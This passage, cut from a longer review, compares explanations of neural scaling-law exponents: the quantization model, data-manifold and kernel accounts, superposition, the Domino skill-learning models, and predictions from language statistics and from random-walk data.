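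p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount on the examples that need it. After a network has learned n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

L − E ∝ Σ_(k>n) k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α/α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the loss falls as N^−α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs at least τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A dataset of D examples contains about Dp_n that use quantum n, so the last quantum learned satisfies Dp_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and therefore

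L − E ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

If α is 0.5, learning ten times as many quanta reduces the avoidable loss to about a third. This takes ten times as many parameters but about 32 times as much data, because the last quanta learned are about 32 times rarer. Loss scales with training steps with the same exponent as with data if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The model also explains how scaling curves can be smooth even though abilities appear suddenly. The network learns each quantum abruptly, but the loss averages over thousands of them, so it falls smoothly.

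Michaud and colleagues tested this by training networks on 500 artificial puzzles. In each, the network had to determine whether an odd number of three particular digits in a string of 100 binary digits were ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell as a power law. But the exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. One reason is that the learning time for a puzzle of frequency p grew as p^−0.81 rather than 1/p, so rare puzzles took less extra time than expected. Putting that into the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35, which explains less than half of the gap.

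These puzzles have quanta by design, so they show that the mechanism can work but not that it works in language. To look for quanta in language, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with rank roughly as a power law with exponent −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the quanta model predicted from a size exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models.

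Michaud and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the measured slope, so it is compatible with any α between about 0.04 and 0.44. That range includes both 0.083 and the Chinchilla value of about 0.35, so the measurement is a very weak test. The loss on most tokens also fell gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most tokens depend on many quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth learning process might be a simpler explanation.

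### A test whose result depends on the fit

The relation between the two exponents tests the quantization model better than the power law itself does. If the size exponent is α, the model predicts a data exponent of α/(1+α), which is always smaller. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published separate exponents for size and data in 2020, from fits without E, and these can be compared with the two Chinchilla fits.

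| Fit | Size exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Chinchilla, Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

Only the original Chinchilla fit has a data exponent smaller than its size exponent. This fit gives the predicted relation its best support, because the prediction is too low by about 0.03, a smaller error than assuming the two exponents are equal would give. However, the program that produced the fit had stopped too early. In the re-analysis, the prediction is too low by 0.11, or about five standard errors, and equal exponents fit well.

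Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from a wider range of studies and found the results too messy to support or contradict their model. The re-analysis doesn't refute the idea of quanta either, because a theorist could keep the quanta and change the assumption about how long rare ones take to learn.

### The shape of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives the same kind of power law from the geometry of the data. The derivation assumes that realistic inputs lie near a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. A photograph has thousands of pixels, for example, but most combinations of pixel values look like noise.

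In their account, the network uses its parameters to divide the manifold into pieces. If the manifold has d dimensions, halving the width of the pieces takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the width shrinks as N^(−1/d). A network that makes a straight-line approximation within each piece has an error proportional to the square of the width, and squaring the error gives a loss proportional to the fourth power:

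L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends this reasoning to the amount of training data, D. The typical distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the data manifold, so both exponents are about 4/d. An exponent of 0.35 implies a manifold with about 11 dimensions, and 0.076 implies about 53.

Researchers can test this explanation by measuring d separately and checking whether the exponent follows it. The expected relation held for networks trained to imitate other networks, but Bahri and colleagues found it less clear for standard image collections. They also found that altering the images or adding noise to them changed the exponent, while merging the classes into broader ones did not. This fits a theory based on the geometry of the inputs. The quantization model would more naturally predict that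 merging classes changes the exponent somewhat, because broader classes require different skills.

A second explanation uses the eigenvalues of a kernel. It assumes that the network is lazy, so its kernel stays fixed, and that the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^−(1+α). The network learns the components with large eigenvalues first. Adding up the eigenvalues of the remaining components gives the same sum as in the quantization model, but learning n components takes a number of examples or parameters proportional to n, so the exponents for data and parameters both equal α.

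The kernel and manifold explanations overlap, because the dimension of the manifold limits how slowly the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel can fall. The kernel explanation is stronger because it requires the eigenvalues at the start of training to determine the exponent. An exponent that improved because the network learned new features would be evidence against the kernel explanation but not necessarily against the manifold one. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that kernel methods fail to learn even simple artificial grammars, so a fixed kernel is unlikely to explain language models.

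*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines some of these ideas in a model that behaves like the quantization model in one limit. In another limit, the loss depends on how well the network can approximate the data distribution. The paper also suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

### Superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes the size exponent to how a network stores features. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. Only m directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a model may need to represent far more features than that. It can leave out the rare ones, or it can represent them all with overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

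The overlaps follow a geometric rule. Among ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

For 50,000 features and a width m of 1,000, the smallest possible overlap is about 0.00098, and doubling the width roughly halves it. When there are many more features than dimensions, this minimum is therefore close to 1/m. If interference between features causes most of the loss, the loss should also fall roughly as 1/m.

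Liu and colleagues checked this in a toy model that compresses a list of features to m numbers and then reconstructs it. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay. With little superposition, the loss depended on the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the quantization model, and followed a power law only when the frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. The exponent rose above 1 only if a few features were much more common than the rest.

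Across four families of real language models, with 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as about the 2.5th power of the width, so a size exponent of 0.35 corresponds to a width exponent of 0.88. Both width exponents are close to 1, but wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the measurements don't isolate the effect of width.

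An exponent of 1 can also arise without superposition. Bahri and colleagues derive it for networks that are very wide relative to their amount of data, where extra width averages out random variation. Adding much more data could distinguish the two explanations, because the averaging explanation should then stop applying while interference between features should remain. A second experiment could change how common the features are while keeping superposition strong. The quantization model predicts that this would change the exponent, whereas the superposition model predicts that it would change only the coefficient.

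Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that generic mechanisms fix all the main exponents of current language models. They say the loss falls as 1/m with width m, as 1/ℓ with the number of layers ℓ, and as the inverse cube root of training time. A transformer has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. When the shape is optimal, width and depth grow in proportion, so each grows as N^(1/3) and the size exponent is 1/3. In one-pass training, where every step uses new text, the data exponent is also about 1/3.

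These values are within two standard errors of the re-analysed Chinchilla exponents, and Liu and Gore also found good fits for the Pythia and Farseer models. They excluded some Chinchilla runs with too little training, because they expect the law to hold only for large, well-trained models. If they are right, the structure of the data mostly affects the coefficients. This contradicts explanations based on manifolds or quanta, in which different data should give different exponents.

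### Skills that fall like dominoes

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reconsider how long networks take to learn rare skills. They trained a network on two tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and most of its progress came after the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect and describe it with three models at different levels of detail.

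The most detailed of these, the Geometry model, represents each skill as a direction in the space of the network's weights. Moving the weights in that direction improves the skill, and each skill contributes to the loss in proportion to its frequency. The experimenter can train the model with any optimiser. With stochastic gradient descent, the time to learn a rare skill is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, as the quantization model assumes.

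Sign gradient descent gives a different result. It moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. While the network is learning the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines almost all the signs. Once the network has learned the common skill, the rare skill's gradient determines the signs, and its small size no longer slows learning. The rare skill therefore takes about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it is. Adam falls between gradient descent and sign gradient descent.

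The Resource model leaves out the weights and treats learning as competition for a limited capacity. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network hasn't learned yet,

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + R)

where η now sets the overall speed and R stands for wasted capacity. R is the only constant that Liu and colleagues have to fit. It changed with the learning rate, the batch size and the noise in the gradients, but not with the number or frequencies of the skills.

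If two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and R is zero, the common skill is 90% learned at time 1.13/η, when the rare one is 23% learned. The rare skill reaches 90% at 1.9/η, about 1.7 times as long. Under ordinary gradient descent, the rare skill would take nine times as long as the common one.

The Domino model is the limit in which R is zero and each skill is far more common than the next. The network learns one skill at a time, and each takes equally long. The number of skills learned is proportional to the number of training steps S, so the loss falls as S^−α. The size and step exponents are therefore equal, which agrees with the re-analysed Chinchilla fit much better than the quantization model does.

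Liu and colleagues do not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling. They trained real networks on the same kind of puzzles Michaud and colleagues used, with four settings of Adam. With the best-performing settings, the exponents tended to lie between the two models' predictions. Both models also predict no power law if frequencies are proportional to 1/k, as word frequencies roughly are. In that case, the Geometry model gives a size exponent of about 0.34. This is very close to Chinchilla's exponent, but it comes from a simulation with only 1,000 skills, and the match could be a coincidence.

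Which model to use depends on the question. The Geometry model can be used to compare optimisers, and it reproduces the fast start and later oscillations of the Lion optimiser. The Domino model is unsuitable for this because it assumes a result that only some optimisers produce. However, the Geometry model is awkward for skills that depend on one another, since nobody knows how to express that dependence as directions in weight space.

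The Resource model handles dependence between skills more easily, because a researcher can make the speed of learning one skill depend on progress with the others. In one experiment, a network learned the parity of two pairs of digits and then quickly learned the parity of all four. It took much longer when the third task used four unrelated digits. To match the curve for the unrelated task, Liu and colleagues had to raise the third skill's frequency by hand from 0.0045 to 0.08 partway through, so the model described that result after the fact and did not predict it.

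The Domino model is detailed enough to suggest a way to speed up training. In the model, learning speed is proportional to the square root of the number of available weights. Giving each of n skills an equal share of the weights makes each one √n times slower to learn, but the network can learn them all at once, so the total time grows as √n instead of n. Separate modules did learn in parallel in a small experiment, but nobody knows how to divide language into skills before training.

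### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues' prediction from the statistics of language avoids the need to identify skills. They assume that a network can use a word only if its statistical connection with the next one stands out from chance. The correlation between tokens falls with their distance n as n^−δ, while the random error in measuring it from D tokens falls as D^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives the furthest distance that the network can use:

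n* ∝ D^(1/(2δ))

A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. If the remaining uncertainty approaches its limit as n^−γ, and the network quickly learns everything within distance n*, the loss falls as

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2δ))

| Text | γ | δ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

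On TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text, and ten times as much text removes about a third of the avoidable loss. Cagnetta and colleagues compared the predictions with exponents from trained networks and found that the confidence intervals overlapped for fits using up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and all 8 points on WikiText.

A more demanding test used the loss curve for each context length separately. The theory predicts how much to rescale each curve so that they all coincide, and the rescaled curves matched closely. A wrong theory would be much less likely to line up a whole family of curves by luck than to match a single exponent.

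The measurement of γ relies on neural networks, because counting every possible context would take far too much text. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated the uncertainty by training language models. Several architectures gave consistent values of γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text rather than the network. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the prediction uses only the decay at shorter distances.

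The tests cover distances of a few tens of tokens, while current models can read more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues do not know whether the theory holds at that scale. They also expect it to fail for shallow networks, which would not learn quickly enough within the usable distance.

The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues found are about half of the 1/3 that Liu and Gore consider universal. The two theories don't quite contradict each other, because Cagnetta and colleagues limited only the amount of data, whereas Liu and Gore describe models that are trained on each text once and could improve with more training steps. A good test would be to train large models for a single pass on each of two text collections with clearly different values of γ/(2δ), since Liu and Gore predict the same exponent for both.

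### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov removed the power laws from the data. They generated sequences from random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, where each step was equally likely to go to any neighbouring node. The loss of small transformers trained to predict the next node still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. Power laws fitted the losses much better than exponentials did.

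This shows that a power law in the loss doesn't require one in the data. The result is also hard to reconcile with the manifold explanation, because the data points are separate symbols that don't lie on any obvious smooth surface. But it doesn't rule out the other explanations for real text, which has many power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that power laws might develop inside the network during training, which nobody has checked yet.

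They then made the data gradually more like language. The size exponent was 0.98 for text in which each token depends only on the previous one, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer one. Real text with the same training settings also gave 0.50. The structure of the data therefore affects the exponent in these small models, contrary to the universality hypothesis. Liu and Gore could reply that the models are too small for their law to apply.

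The evidence that architecture matters is more mixed. Two-layer and four-layer transformers had almost the same size exponent on real text, 0.501 and 0.506. A two-layer model with the standard scaling of weights and learning rates had an exponent of 0.354, compared with 0.501 under µP. The two experiments also used different context lengths and batch sizes, so Barkeshli and colleagues can't attribute this large improvement to µP alone.

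The same experiments give mixed support for the quantization model. With standard scaling, the data exponent was 0.511, almost twice the predicted 0.26. For the four-layer model under µP, it was 0.362, close to the predicted 0.34. Because the predicted relation holds only for certain training settings, it can't depend on the frequencies of skills alone.

The puzzle experiments with different settings of Adam show that the optimiser can change the exponents, though Barkeshli and colleagues didn't compare optimisers. They argue that a perfect optimiser might remove the power law in size, because small models often fail to learn functions that they could represent. If so, the size exponent partly measures how badly current methods train small networks, and a model that explains the exponent only by the number of skills a network can hold will be wrong even when it fits the data.
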